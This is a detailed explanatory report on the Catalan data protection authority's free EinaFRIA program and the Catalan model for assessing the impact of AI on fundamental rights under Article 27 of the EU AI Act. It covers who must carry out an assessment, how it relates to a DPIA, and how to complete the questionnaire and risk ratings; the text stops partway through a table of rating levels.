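# APDCAT's free tool for assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights

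## What APDCAT released and where it came from

EinaFRIA is a free desktop program that guides an organisation through assessing how an AI system could harm people's fundamental rights and deciding what to do about it. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) published version 1.0.0 on 7 October 2026. *Eina* is Catalan for "tool", and FRIA stands for fundamental rights impact assessment.

Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reviewed the download page and the 12-page manual on the day of release. APDCAT offers separate builds for Windows, macOS and Linux, each with a published checksum. The interface is available in Catalan, Spanish and English, and users can switch languages partway through without losing any entries. APDCAT also supplies an example assessment in the program's own file format, as an illustration that users should adapt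 to their own system and setting. Users can export the finished assessment as a PDF or Word file. The download page also links to a PDF of about 1 MB that sets out the method behind the program, and APDCAT recommends in the manual that users keep it at hand.

APDCAT is an independent public body that supervises how the Catalan public sector, and private bodies that carry out public functions, handle personal data. It also supervises public and private universities in the Catalan system. Its founding statute, published in Spain's official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2010), empowers it to inspect, impose sanctions, and approve recommendations and instructions. According to APDCAT (2025), it is also one of the authorities responsible for protecting fundamental rights under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Anyone can download the tool, though, so some users will answer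 to a different regulator.

### The terms

A fundamental right is a basic entitlement that a constitution or similar text guarantees to people, such as privacy, non-discrimination or freedom of expression. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) lists these rights for EU law. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) use that list in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, the Croatian edition of the method behind the tool. They add that "human rights", the term used in international law, refers to largely the same rights.

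A FRIA is an assessment, made before an organisation starts using an AI system, of how that use could harm people's fundamental rights and what the organisation will do about it. It covers one system in one setting. Mantelero and colleagues give the example of AI video surveillance, which may be proportionate where crime is high, despite its effects on privacy and the freedom to assemble and protest, but would not be justified in a quiet district with no comparable public interest. Assessing the technology in general would therefore be of little use. They also want the assessment repeated when circumstances change, because its conclusions can become outdated.

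The AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it under its own authority. A firm that sells software for marking exams is a provider, and a university that marks exams with it is a deployer. The Act imposes stricter duties on *high-risk* systems, which in this report are mainly those used in an area listed in Annex III, such as education or employment. Article 27 requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), most of them from December 2027.

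The FRIA is often discussed alongside an older assessment, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a DPIA when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people. The two assessments overlap a good deal in practice. But Mantelero and colleagues point out that the AI Act is meant to protect people's rights whether or not a system uses personal data.

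The user of the tool describes an AI system and picks out the rights it could affect. For each right, the user rates how probable the harm is, what share of the people subject to the system it could reach, how serious it would be, and how hard it would be to overcome and reverse. The program uses these four ratings to assign that right a single level of low, medium, high or very high. The user then adds the planned safeguards, and a second, residual level shows how much of the problem should remain. In a university's assessment of an exam-marking system, for example, the rights to education and data protection would each have their own level.

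### From a working group to a program

The method is about two years older than the software. It is based on an article by Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origins of the duty to carry out these assessments and sets out the key elements of a template for them.

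By then Mantelero was also leading a working group on the FRIA in Catalonia. It was the first working group of DPD en xarxa, a network APDCAT had set up in July 2023 for data protection officers, who monitor their organisations' compliance with data protection law. Eleven officers from public and private bodies took part, so the template came largely from people who could expect to fill it in themselves. Mantelero wrote the resulting document with people from two Barcelona universities, the bank CaixaBank and the city council of Sant Feliu de Llobregat.

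The AI Act requires certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights but gives little guidance on how. In Politecnico di Torino's *A new model for Artificial Intelligence design and development* (2025), Mantelero complained that some of the methods then available had shortcomings, while others had never been tested on a concrete case or lacked detailed evidence of how they performed. The group responded by testing its own method on real projects while developing it.

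APDCAT presented the result, the Catalan model, to the Parliament of Catalonia on 28 January 2025, International Data Protection Day. It consists of a method, a template and a set of worked cases. APDCAT described it as the first FRIA methodology in Europe "applied to specific cases". This is a narrower claim than being the first methodology, and Mantelero acknowledges in his own complaint that others existed. In its announcement, APDCAT listed four real cases, in education, personnel management, cancer treatment and a voice assistant for the elderly. In a report on a later presentation in Brazil, it counted five. The extra one may come from the education entry, which covers both assessing learning outcomes and predicting dropout.

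The opinions in the model are those of its authors and do not necessarily reflect APDCAT's official view. Neither APDCAT nor the authors accept liability for what people do based on it. Its Creative Commons licence permits free copying with attribution but prohibits commercial use and the distribution of altered versions.

Plans for software became public in October 2025. Joana Marí Cardona, APDCAT's data protection officer and a coordinator of the model, spoke in favour of it at an AI congress in Barcelona on 22 and 23 October. In its account of the event, APDCAT said it was designing an application to automate the identification and mitigation of risks. Albert Serra Pagès, who coordinates technology and information security at the authority, then showed a prototype to more than a hundred data protection officers at a meeting in L'Hospitalet de Llobregat, which AOC, Catalonia's open administration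 consortium, dates to 30 October. According to APDCAT's *II DPD en xarxa Meeting*, the aim was to move the model from paper to a digital form that guides users step by step.

Rijo rightly notes that the documents published with EinaFRIA do not explicitly connect it to the application announced in 2025. There is little doubt that they are connected, however, because both the prototype and EinaFRIA are APDCAT applications of the Catalan FRIA model.

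APDCAT had made this kind of program before. Since 2020 it has distributed a desktop application for DPIAs (AIPD in Catalan), and it released a rebuilt version in autumn 2025. APDCAT says the program works "locally and in isolation" and that the user answers predefined questions about the data, the people involved and the legal basis, estimates the level of each risk, chooses from a catalogue of security measures, and receives a report. EinaFRIA is very similar and uses the same four levels, from low to very high. One difference is that the DPIA program takes its catalogue of measures from Spain's National Security Framework, an existing standard for public-sector information systems. APDCAT's leaflet for the program, *Data Protection Impact Assessment tool*, describes the resulting reports as "non-binding".

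An organisation whose AI system processes personal data may well need both a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and filling in separate forms for each is tedious. Another working group in the network took up the problem in 2025, and the network's site now has a 64-page combined template, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. EinaFRIA follows the original model, which covers only the FRIA.

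### Who has taken up the model

In late 2025, the newspaper Ara reported in *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights* that the Basque Country, Croatia, Malta and Brazil had "adopted" the model, though the word means something rather different in each case.

Croatia's data protection authority has gone furthest in formally supporting the model. In March 2025 it published a full translation, which gives Croatian organisations the whole template and the worked cases in their own language. According to APDCAT, the authority also recommends the model within its own remit.

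The Basque data protection authority (AVPD, 2025) announced a signed agreement with APDCAT on 5 June 2025. The two authorities commit to promoting the model among the bodies in their areas, sharing cases of its use, and supporting each other's training. They may also agree to work together on putting the model into practice. The agreement does not require Basque bodies to use it.

Brazil's national authority, the ANPD, signed a memorandum of understanding with APDCAT at the Global Privacy Assembly in Seoul later the same year. ANPD president Waldemar Gonçalves said the main point of the agreement was to use the Catalan model as a reference in Brazil. The memorandum also covers joint research, training and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments for AI projects. Because Brazil is outside the EU, the model's use there has to be justified by its merits rather than by Article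 27.

The evidence for Malta is a free full-day workshop that the Maltese data protection commissioner's office held with Mantelero on 23 October 2025 (IDPC, 2025). Participants worked in groups on a practical case, identifying the rights at stake and rating the likelihood and severity of the risks, and Mantelero then went through their findings. The office mentions neither a translation nor an agreement, so it is too strong to say that Malta "adopted" the tool.

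APDCAT says that the Catalan government is incorporating the model into its plans for governing AI. Its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) goes further, listing the government, various Catalan institutions and the Croatian and Basque authorities as having adopted the model, though this is APDCAT's own description in a competition entry. All these announcements show that regulators like the model and are willing to recommend it. None of them includes the number of organisations that have completed an assessment with it, and a regulator's endorsement is a poor guide to that number. The European Commission will also soon have its own official questionnaire, which it has published in draft.

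### Working offline, and what the program cannot know

APDCAT states that EinaFRIA runs on the user's device and "does not establish remote connections". This matters because a half-finished FRIA is sensitive. It may name the models inside a system, the groups of people the system could treat badly and the safeguards that are not yet in place. If EinaFRIA were a website, the draft would pass through a server, and if APDCAT ran that server, the draft would sit with an authority that can inspect and sanction many of the users. With a local application, the organisation decides who sees the draft and when, which makes it easier to write a candid first rating.

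The protection does not guard against a colleague with access to the same computer, or against a Word export sent to the wrong address. APDCAT published a more detailed security note, *Seguretat de l'aplicatiu*, for its older DPIA program. That program opens no ports, uses neither the organisation's network nor the internet, and needs no user accounts or passwords. It saves its work as plain structured text files, so anyone who can open the file can read the assessment. EinaFRIA may not match the older program on every point, but an IT department can check its network use by monitoring its traffic.

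The checksums let users detect whether a downloaded copy has been altered. A checksum is a short string of characters computed from a file, here with the SHA-256 procedure, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The user computes the checksum of the downloaded copy and compares it with the one on APDCAT's page. In its note for the older program, APDCAT explains that a copy from elsewhere might contain a vulnerability someone has inserted. A match shows that the copy is the one APDCAT released, but doesn't show whether the assessments it produces are good.

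In a passage that Rijo quotes, APDCAT warns that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization", and it leaves each organisation to work out what they mean for its own system. The program never runs the AI system under assessment and has no independent information about it. If a user rates a probable harm as improbable, the level comes out too low, and the exported report looks just as orderly. Two organisations with the same software and similar users could arrive at different levels for the same right, and the program alone could not show which had judged better.

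The assessment therefore depends heavily on who carries it out. Mantelero and colleagues insist that a layperson cannot do a FRIA, because it requires expert knowledge of fundamental rights, AI design and the social setting. APDCAT's award entry recommends a team drawn from several professions. The university in Turin was more optimistic about the effort involved, reporting from the worked cases that people "with appropriate backgrounds" could complete the assessment without much trouble. A small town council with one part-time data protection officer can download the program in a few minutes, but it may have to look outside for the rest of the team.

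## Deciding whether an assessment is required

Before an organisation puts such a team together, it should check whether Article 27 of the AI Act requires a FRIA at all, because many private companies fall outside it. A deployer can find out where it stands by answering three questions in order:

1. Does the system serve one of the high-risk uses in Annex III?
2. Is the deployer a public body or a private provider of public services, or does it use the system for credit scoring or for pricing life or health insurance?
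3. Does an exception apply?

The deployer must carry out an assessment if the answers are yes, yes and no. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments changed other parts of Article 27 but not these conditions.

### Which systems and which deployers

Annex III lists uses of AI that can seriously affect people's lives. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs for recruitment and scoring loan applicants. The law also classes some systems as high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. Article 27 does not cover this second group, so a public hospital that buys a surgical robot may be using a high-risk system without having to carry out a FRIA for it.

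A system can serve a listed use and still not count as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that meet certain conditions and pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider judges whether its system qualifies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, still requires the provider to document that judgement before the system goes on the market and to register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the document. A deployer would be wise to ask for it too, because a mistake by the provider could lead the deployer to skip a required assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates their personal circumstances or behaviour. This rules out much of the ranking and scoring that Annex III covers.

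Public bodies, such as ministries, town councils and public universities, must do a FRIA for almost any Annex III use. So must private organisations that provide public services, such as a company that runs a publicly funded school. It will not always be obvious whether a private firm's work counts as a public service. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a draft explanatory notice to go with the official template. The notice covers, among other things, which deployers must do an assessment.

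Any organisation that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do an assessment, including banks and insurers with no public role. Article 27 doesn't apply to other private companies, even when their systems are high-risk. A private retailer that sorts job applications with AI must meet the Act's general duties for deployers of high-risk systems, but it doesn't have to do a FRIA.

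Article 27 makes one exception, for point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in critical infrastructure. A city that uses AI to keep road traffic safe, for example, does not need a FRIA for that use. Some activities fall outside the AI Act entirely, including uses that are exclusively military or for national security, and systems built and put into service solely for scientific research. The Act also exempts testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so calling the first months of use a pilot does not exempt an organisation. The Act also applies to organisations based outside the EU if their system's output is for use in the EU.

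### What the assessment must contain

Article 27(1) sets out six elements, lettered (a) to (f):

- (a) a description of the deployer's own processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
- (b) the period over which it intends to use the system, and how often;
- (c) the categories of people and groups that this use is likely to affect in the specific context;
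- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people and groups, taking into account the information the provider has supplied;
- (e) a description of how it will put human oversight into practice, following the instructions for use;
- (f) the measures it will take if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

Only element (d) calls for a judgement about how much harm the system could do, and Article 27 doesn't prescribe a scale or method for that judgement. Elsewhere the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Catalan model uses the same two dimensions but splits each in two.

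Elements (d) and (e) both depend on documents from the provider. A deployer that signs a contract before seeing the instructions for use may be unable to complete its assessment, so the time to ask for them is during procurement.

### Timing, reuse and notification

The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system, but does not have to repeat it each time it uses the same system in the same way. In similar cases, it may also rely on a FRIA from an earlier project or on an impact assessment the provider has already carried out.

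The Act doesn't specify how similar the cases must be. Element (c) concerns the people affected in one specific context, and a provider selling to hundreds of customers can't know who those people are in each place. Its assessment may explain well how the system fails, but the deployer still has to work out whom those failures would hurt. This fits the Catalan model's requirement that an assessment cover one system in one setting.

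If the deployer considers, during use, that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date, it must update the information. There is no fixed interval for this, so it makes sense to put a review date in the original report to help the deployer notice changes.

After completing the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) of the results and submit the completed official template. Deployers may be exempt from this if an authority has allowed the system into use under Article 46(1) for exceptional reasons such as public security. Article 27 does not require the deployer to send anything to the people affected. Article 26 separately requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system if it makes or helps make decisions about them.

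An authority that protects fundamental rights, such as APDCAT, can obtain the documents from the market surveillance authority when it needs them for its work. The amended Article 77 also lets the market surveillance authority request them from the deployer on the rights authority's behalf. A FRIA may therefore also be read by an authority with more expertise in rights than the market surveillance authority.

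### The move to December 2027

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties mainly because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

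If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption applies by type and model, so once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, later units of the same unchanged design are also exempt. On this reading, a bank could buy a scoring product in 2029 that first went on sale in 2026 and would not need a FRIA until someone significantly redesigned it. This is odd, because a loan applicant's risk of unfair treatment doesn't depend on when the software was launched.

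Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the systems' design never changes.

### Penalties

The Act sets no specific EU-wide fine for failing to do a FRIA. Article 99(4), the main list of fines for operators, sets a maximum of €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces the amended text). The list includes deployers' general duties under Article 26. Article 27, which requires the FRIA, was not on the list in the older text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the 2026 amendment added only an item on duties under Article 25.

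The duty is still mandatory. Article 99(1) requires each member state to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act, which may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. The penalty for a missing FRIA will therefore depend on national law and may differ between, say, Spain and Croatia.

A small group of deployers faces the higher EU fines. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that helps to enforce the Act. It directly supervises certain systems, mainly those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. For these systems, it can impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for breaches of any applicable provision, including those not listed in that article. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. A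 town council that buys its software remains under national supervision.

### How the FRIA relates to a DPIA

The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, lists the grounds for a DPIA in its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). The first is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. Scoring loan applicants is a clear example, and it also calls for a FRIA.

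The 2026 amendment to Article 27(4) allows a deployer to cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA, or to copy them into it. For example, a bank that has already described its scoring process and customers in a DPIA can reuse those pages. Under the earlier text, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page still carries, a FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. This left unclear whether the FRIA had to repeat the shared material.

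Reusing a DPIA may not be enough, because the deployer still has to cover all six elements and a DPIA may omit some of them. The GDPR requires a DPIA to consider risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, so a thorough one could in principle cover discrimination or access to education as well as privacy. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an unofficial note for researchers seeking EU funds, Mantelero (2026) argues that this rarely happens in practice. Based on an analysis of existing DPIAs, he concludes that "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

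Mantelero explains that people who assess every right through a DPIA end up justifying their decision in data protection terms, such as whether the processing is lawful or collects too much data. Their reasoning about the other rights is then no longer visible. One of his examples, a companion robot for schoolchildren, shows how this could happen. A DPIA would cover what the robot records, who can see the recordings and when the school deletes them. The school could get all of that right and never ask what values the robot suggests to the children, although this bears on their education and freedom of thought.

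His argument is about how organisations carry out DPIAs, and a careful team could avoid the problem. But people filling in a form full of questions about data tend to write about data. It makes sense to reuse the DPIA's descriptions of the system and the people involved, and to consider the other rights from scratch.

### The combined template

The combined template from DPD en xarxa has a shared opening part, then a test of whether each assessment is required, and then a separate rating part for each.

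The opening part begins with six yes-or-no questions about the project, including whether it uses personal data, whether it involves a practice that the AI Act prohibits, and whether less intrusive methods, such as synthetic data, could achieve the same results. The user also marks the project's stage, from research to deployment. The user then gives a fuller description, covering the data, the processing operations, the AI system and everyone involved. The user enters all this once, and both assessments use it.

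The tool next covers whether each assessment is required, with about five pages for the DPIA and two for the FRIA. Separate tests are useful because the answers can differ. For example, a private retailer that profiles its customers for marketing may need a DPIA but not a FRIA. The reverse can occur when a high-risk system uses no personal data.

The DPIA part takes up forty pages. It covers the legal basis and necessity of the processing, including whether data can lawfully be used to train AI, and the controls that protect rights such as access and erasure. It ends with data security risks, which the user rates for impact and probability before and after adding security controls. The FRIA part takes up the last five pages and contains a scoping questionnaire and the Catalan model's rating tables. The index lists no step that merges the two sets of ratings, so a project can be rated low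 risk for data security and high risk for non-discrimination.

This separation partly meets Mantelero's objection, since the other rights have their own questions and ratings. The order makes it slightly less effective, because a team that has just completed forty pages on data protection may be tempted to rush the last five.

The combined template is the better choice when a system uses personal data and the organisation needs both assessments but has started neither. Using APDCAT's two desktop programs instead would mean describing the same project twice. EinaFRIA makes more sense when the DPIA is already finished, since the deployer can refer to it under Article 27(4), or when the system uses no personal data. It also suits users who want a program to work out the levels for them.

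### Three invented cases

A town hall plans to introduce a system in 2028 that ranks applicants for social housing. Social housing is very likely one of the essential public services that Annex III covers, and the system evaluates people's circumstances, so the provider can't rely on the Article 6(3) exemption. Because the town hall is a public body and no exception applies, it must complete a FRIA before the first ranking and send the results to the market surveillance authority. It will almost certainly need a DPIA as well, so the combined template is a good fit. If a neighbouring town has already assessed the same system, the town hall may draw on that work, but only after checking that the applicants are similar, because a ranking that works acceptably for long-settled families could treat recent arrivals badly. If the town hall had installed the system in 2026 and left its design unchanged,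 it would have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

A private bank wants to use a new AI model to score loan applicants. Article 27 applies because the model is for credit scoring, even though the bank provides no public service. The bank must complete a FRIA before first using the model. It also needs a DPIA, because the model evaluates people automatically with serious consequences for them. Most banks will already have a DPIA for their lending, so this bank could use EinaFRIA for the rights the DPIA doesn't cover and refer to the DPIA for the description of the data. The bank also uses AI to sort job applications. That system is high-risk too, but the bank doesn't need a FRIA for it, because recruitment is not one of the two uses for which every deployer must complete one.

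A private shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries and returns. This is not an Annex III use, so the shop can stop at the first question. It still has to consider data protection law, and the AI Act's transparency rules in Article 50 are relevant to chatbots. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that those rules have applied since 2 August 2026, despite the delay for high-risk systems. If the shop let the chatbot decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would be using AI for credit scoring. Once the duty applies, it would need a FRIA before switching on that function.

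## Describing the system and choosing the affected rights

An organisation that needs an assessment begins by describing the system, the people it could harm and the rights at stake. All the later ratings depend on this description, so they will leave out any group the team overlooks here.

### Project data and Section A

According to Rijo, the manual divides the work in EinaFRIA into six steps, and users can go back to earlier ones without losing anything. In step 1, the user enters the system's name, version and owner, the AI models it uses and a short description. The program won't save a project without a name. Recording the version and models carefully also matters, because suppliers replace models and later readers need to know which one the team assessed.

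Step 2 is Section A of the Catalan model's planning questionnaire. The table gives invented answers to its six questions for the town hall that plans to rank applicants for social housing.

| Question | A useful answer | An empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Put the most urgent of 900 applications first, because staff take five months to read them all | "Improve efficiency" |
| Main features | Scores income, household size and current housing; an officer sees the score before opening the file | "An advanced housing solution" |
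| Countries of use | Spain, in this town only; the supplier trained the system on applications from another country | "Spain" |
| Types of data | Income and family data; disability, which is health data and so a special category under the GDPR; non-personal data on vacant flats | "Personal data" |
| People affected | Applicants, their children and other household members, and people who can't manage the online form | "Users" |
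| People responsible | The supplier trains and updates the system; the housing department decides; a named officer can overrule a score | "The town hall and the supplier" |

Copying the supplier's description is the easiest way to produce empty answers, because it was written for any customer and leaves out what happens to the family at the bottom of this town hall's list. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a training module from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), recommends describing the decisions the system influences as well as its purpose and technical details.

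The answer on aims should also explain why the organisation needs AI. Mantelero considers this the key question and wants the team to ask it again at the end, once it knows the risks. He points to a Canadian government form on which officials state whether they considered a non-automated process, why they preferred automation and what would happen without the system. The Catalan questionnaire has no separate question about alternatives, so a team could easily skip them. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, says an assessment must inform the decision to deploy a system, not merely justify it afterwards.

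The question about people affected is hard to answer because many of them never use the system. One of the Catalan test cases is a company's tool that ranks employees by their suitability for a vacancy, whether or not they have applied. Only the human resources staff use it, but it can affect the career of anyone on the list. Another case is ATENEA, a voice assistant for older people who live alone. Its team first described the people affected as users over 65 who are mentally able to operate the device. When the team later considered access to services, it also counted people who had no device because they lacked money or information. It therefore makes sense to return to Section A after choosing the rights.

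### Risks in the system and risks from its setting

Mantelero and colleagues distinguish risks in the system itself from risks that arise where an organisation uses it. A benefits tool has the first kind of risk if its training data include too few people from a minority, because it may misjudge their claims wherever it is used. The second kind arises if a hospital's scanner produces poor images, because otherwise good cancer-detection software may then miss tumours, which harms patients' right to health.

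The setting can matter even when the equipment works properly. In APDCAT's example, video surveillance is proportionate in a high-crime district but not in a quiet one. The supplier's test results can't show whether the surveillance is proportionate, because they contain no information about the district.

To tell whether a risk comes from the setting, the organisation can ask whether it would disappear if the same system were moved elsewhere. The answer affects what the organisation can do about the risk, since Mantelero notes that the surroundings may be harder to control and change than the system. For example, a town hall whose supplier can retrain a model still can't quickly give every applicant an internet connection.

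### Section B: choosing the rights

In Section B the team names the rights the system could affect and the law that protects them. The Charter sets out its rights in 50 articles, grouped under dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice. ADAPT Centre (2025), an Irish research centre, observes that earlier impact assessments covered one right or a group of related rights, while a FRIA presumably has to consider every right the system might affect. The safest method is to go through the whole Charter and write down a reason for each right kept and each right seriously considered but dropped.

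The test case closest to this method is a university platform that predicts which students may drop out. Its team reviewed the rights in the Charter and kept human dignity, private and family life, data protection and non-discrimination, giving reasons for each. For non-discrimination, for example, it explained that the algorithm may ignore relevant factors and may repeat past bias because it learns from historical data. The team also considered the right to education but dropped it because the system doesn't restrict access to education. That reason is open to dispute, but the team wrote it down, so readers can challenge it.

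The ATENEA team listed six rights and gave no reasons for leaving out the others. The list omits the rights of the elderly (Article 25) and respect for private and family life (Article 7), although the device sits in older people's homes and listens for a wake phrase. The team may have had good reasons, but a reader can't tell whether it considered and rejected these rights or never thought of them.

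A good reason explains how the harm would happen. Mantelero points out that any automated decision about free health care has some effect on the right to health. He thinks a FRIA should focus on harmful decisions that result from problems in the system's design, context or functioning, such as a biased algorithm that wrongly refuses someone treatment. "May affect non-discrimination" is therefore too vague, while the team can later rate and act on a reason like "Gives points for years of residence, which puts recent arrivals last."

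A common mistake is to select only data protection, or only data protection and privacy. A data protection officer usually writes the first draft, and the team in the cancer case, which involved a tool that predicts patients' response to treatment from medical images, acknowledged that such officers don't necessarily know the other rights well. An officer can consult specialists once the team has identified the affected rights, but identifying them requires some knowledge of those rights. If the list contains only privacy and data protection (Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter), the team should go through the Charter again with someone from outside the privacy office.

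The rest of Section B covers the relevant laws, the courts and other bodies, and the most important rulings. A useful answer explains what these mean for the system. The university and cancer teams wrote "not applicable" under rulings, which is hard to accept for systems that raise questions of data protection and discrimination. The ATENEA team cited three Constitutional Court judgments, but two concern effective judicial protection, and the team didn't explain how those relate to a voice assistant.

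Assessing a system takes more legal work when it is used in more than one country. The cancer team planned to test its tool outside Europe and found that few organisations had the resources to compare how each country protects each right. The team asked for guidance on the minimum content of each right, organised by region or legal tradition.

### Section C and Section D: controls, suppliers and other parties

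Section C covers the controls already in place. The team lists its procedures for assessing effects on rights, including any outside participation, and any earlier assessments of particular issues, such as data protection, or features, such as biometrics. The company with the staffing tool gave a full answer, describing internal development rules based on the Spanish data protection agency's audit guide, a DPIA that also considered other rights, and a review by a corporate committee.

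The cancer team answered that it would set up an ethics committee and that a DPIA was necessary. These are sensible plans, but a team that treats plans as existing controls will underestimate the risk that exists before new safeguards are added. A useful answer gives the date of each control and what it found or changed.

In Section D, the team identifies the affected communities and the other people and authorities it should involve. It also states whether business partners took part in the assessment, whether the provider checked its suppliers for effects on rights and promoted standards or audits among them, whether anyone has publicly reported the possible effects, and whether managers and procurement staff have been trained in fundamental rights.

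The test teams answered many of these questions with "no" or "not applicable". The ATENEA team wrote that nobody had checked the supply chain and that the law didn't require this. That answer is candid, but it doesn't help a reader judge the supplier. It would be more useful to record what the organisation asked the supplier and how the supplier responded, including any refusal to answer, which is worth knowing about before signing a contract.

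Mantelero and colleagues say that no questionnaire can cover every system and setting, and they expect teams to add their own questions. For the housing system, a team might ask how applicants without a fixed address enter it.

### Who should be in the room

The Catalan model treats a FRIA as an expert assessment mainly because of this need for judgement. Mantelero argues that experts can offset the usual weaknesses of questionnaires, such as badly chosen questions, gaps in information and people's tendency to confirm what they already believe. He also warns that a questionnaire alone can't capture the context, and that automating it makes this worse because automation requires uniformity. EinaFRIA partly addresses this by adding a method for rating risks, but the team still has to supply the local knowledge.

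In the test cases, an expert within each organisation, usually the data protection officer, wrote a first analysis and went through it with a FRIA specialist. Experts from all the participating organisations then discussed it, and the organisation's own experts reviewed it a final time. With suitable people, a first round took two or three meetings of up to three hours. Someone who downloads EinaFRIA doesn't get help from the specialist or the group, so a first attempt will probably take longer.

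For the housing system, a reasonable team would include the officer who will use the scores, a social worker who knows the applicants, a lawyer familiar with equality and social rights, the data protection officer and someone who understands the model. This last person may have to come from the supplier.

The Dutch government has a similar assessment, which Utrecht University developed and tested on 15 algorithms already in public use. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025) emphasises the role of an independent supervisor who leads the discussion. The developer should attend even if the organisation bought the system, and the suggested participants include representatives of an interest group or citizens' panel. Each assessment took five hours of meetings, and one led to the end of a fraud detection algorithm. Participants found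 some questions ambiguous but often clarified them by talking to each other and the supervisor. However, the teams had all volunteered, so they were probably more willing than average.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed AI developers, sellers and users for *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025). Slides on the findings report that awareness of how AI affects fundamental rights is limited and that self-assessment has limits. They recommend using interdisciplinary teams and consulting stakeholders.

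### What part affected people should have

The Catalan model offers little help with such consultation. Mantelero and colleagues note that involving relevant stakeholders can help a team judge likelihood and severity, and Sections C and D prompt the team to consider involving them. But Russo Botero and Scott, writing for a Spanish consumer federation, correctly object that the model gives no specific guidance on public participation. Section D is about who *should* be involved, so a team can complete it without speaking to any of those people.

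The test cases show this. The university named families and teachers but recorded no consultation with them. The company named only its own evaluation and legal teams, though it informed staff and their representatives about the tool. ATENEA is the best example because older people and their carers helped to design the device, but that is different from helping to assess its risks.

The argument for involving affected people is that they know things experts don't. ECNL notes, for example, that migrant organisations can point out that a welfare system may wrongly exclude or flag people with informal housing or mismatched documents. A lawyer can explain whether this would breach a right but may never have thought of the situation. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European national human rights institutions, calls stakeholder engagement essential to a FRIA, while Recital 96 of the AI Act only encourages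 it.

Consultation takes time and money, and Russo Botero and Scott warn that it can become "participation washing", in which an organisation invites people in to make a decision look legitimate without letting them influence it. They suggest looking at who is represented, how early participants join and how much power they have, including whether they can say no to the system. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) argues that affected communities and worker representatives need enough information to test whether safeguards work in practice.

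The critics are right about the gap, but the model doesn't prevent a team from filling it. The Dutch approach is practical, with the organisation running its surveys or citizens' panels beforehand and bringing the results to the expert meetings. The town hall could talk to applicants, including some who gave up on the form, before it chooses the rights. It could then record under Section D whom it spoke to, what they said and what it changed as a result. If it changed nothing, it should explain why.

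## Rating each right on four indicators

After choosing the rights, the team rates each one on four indicators: probability, exposure (the share of people the harm could reach), gravity and effort (how hard the harm is to overcome and reverse). Probability and exposure together give the *likelihood* of harm, a broader use of the word than in everyday English, while gravity and effort give its *severity*. Likelihood and severity then determine the overall impact on that right.

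The Dutch government's assessment, by contrast, grades how seriously an algorithm affects a right but not how likely it is to do so. Mantelero considers that incomplete, because a serious harm that will almost certainly happen is a bigger risk than an equally serious one that probably won't.

### The four scales

Mantelero and colleagues define four levels for each indicator. In paraphrase, they are:

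| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Harm is unlikely or very unlikely | It could affect few or very few of the people concerned | Minor harm to people's exercise of their rights | People get over it easily, perhaps after some irritation or time spent correcting information |
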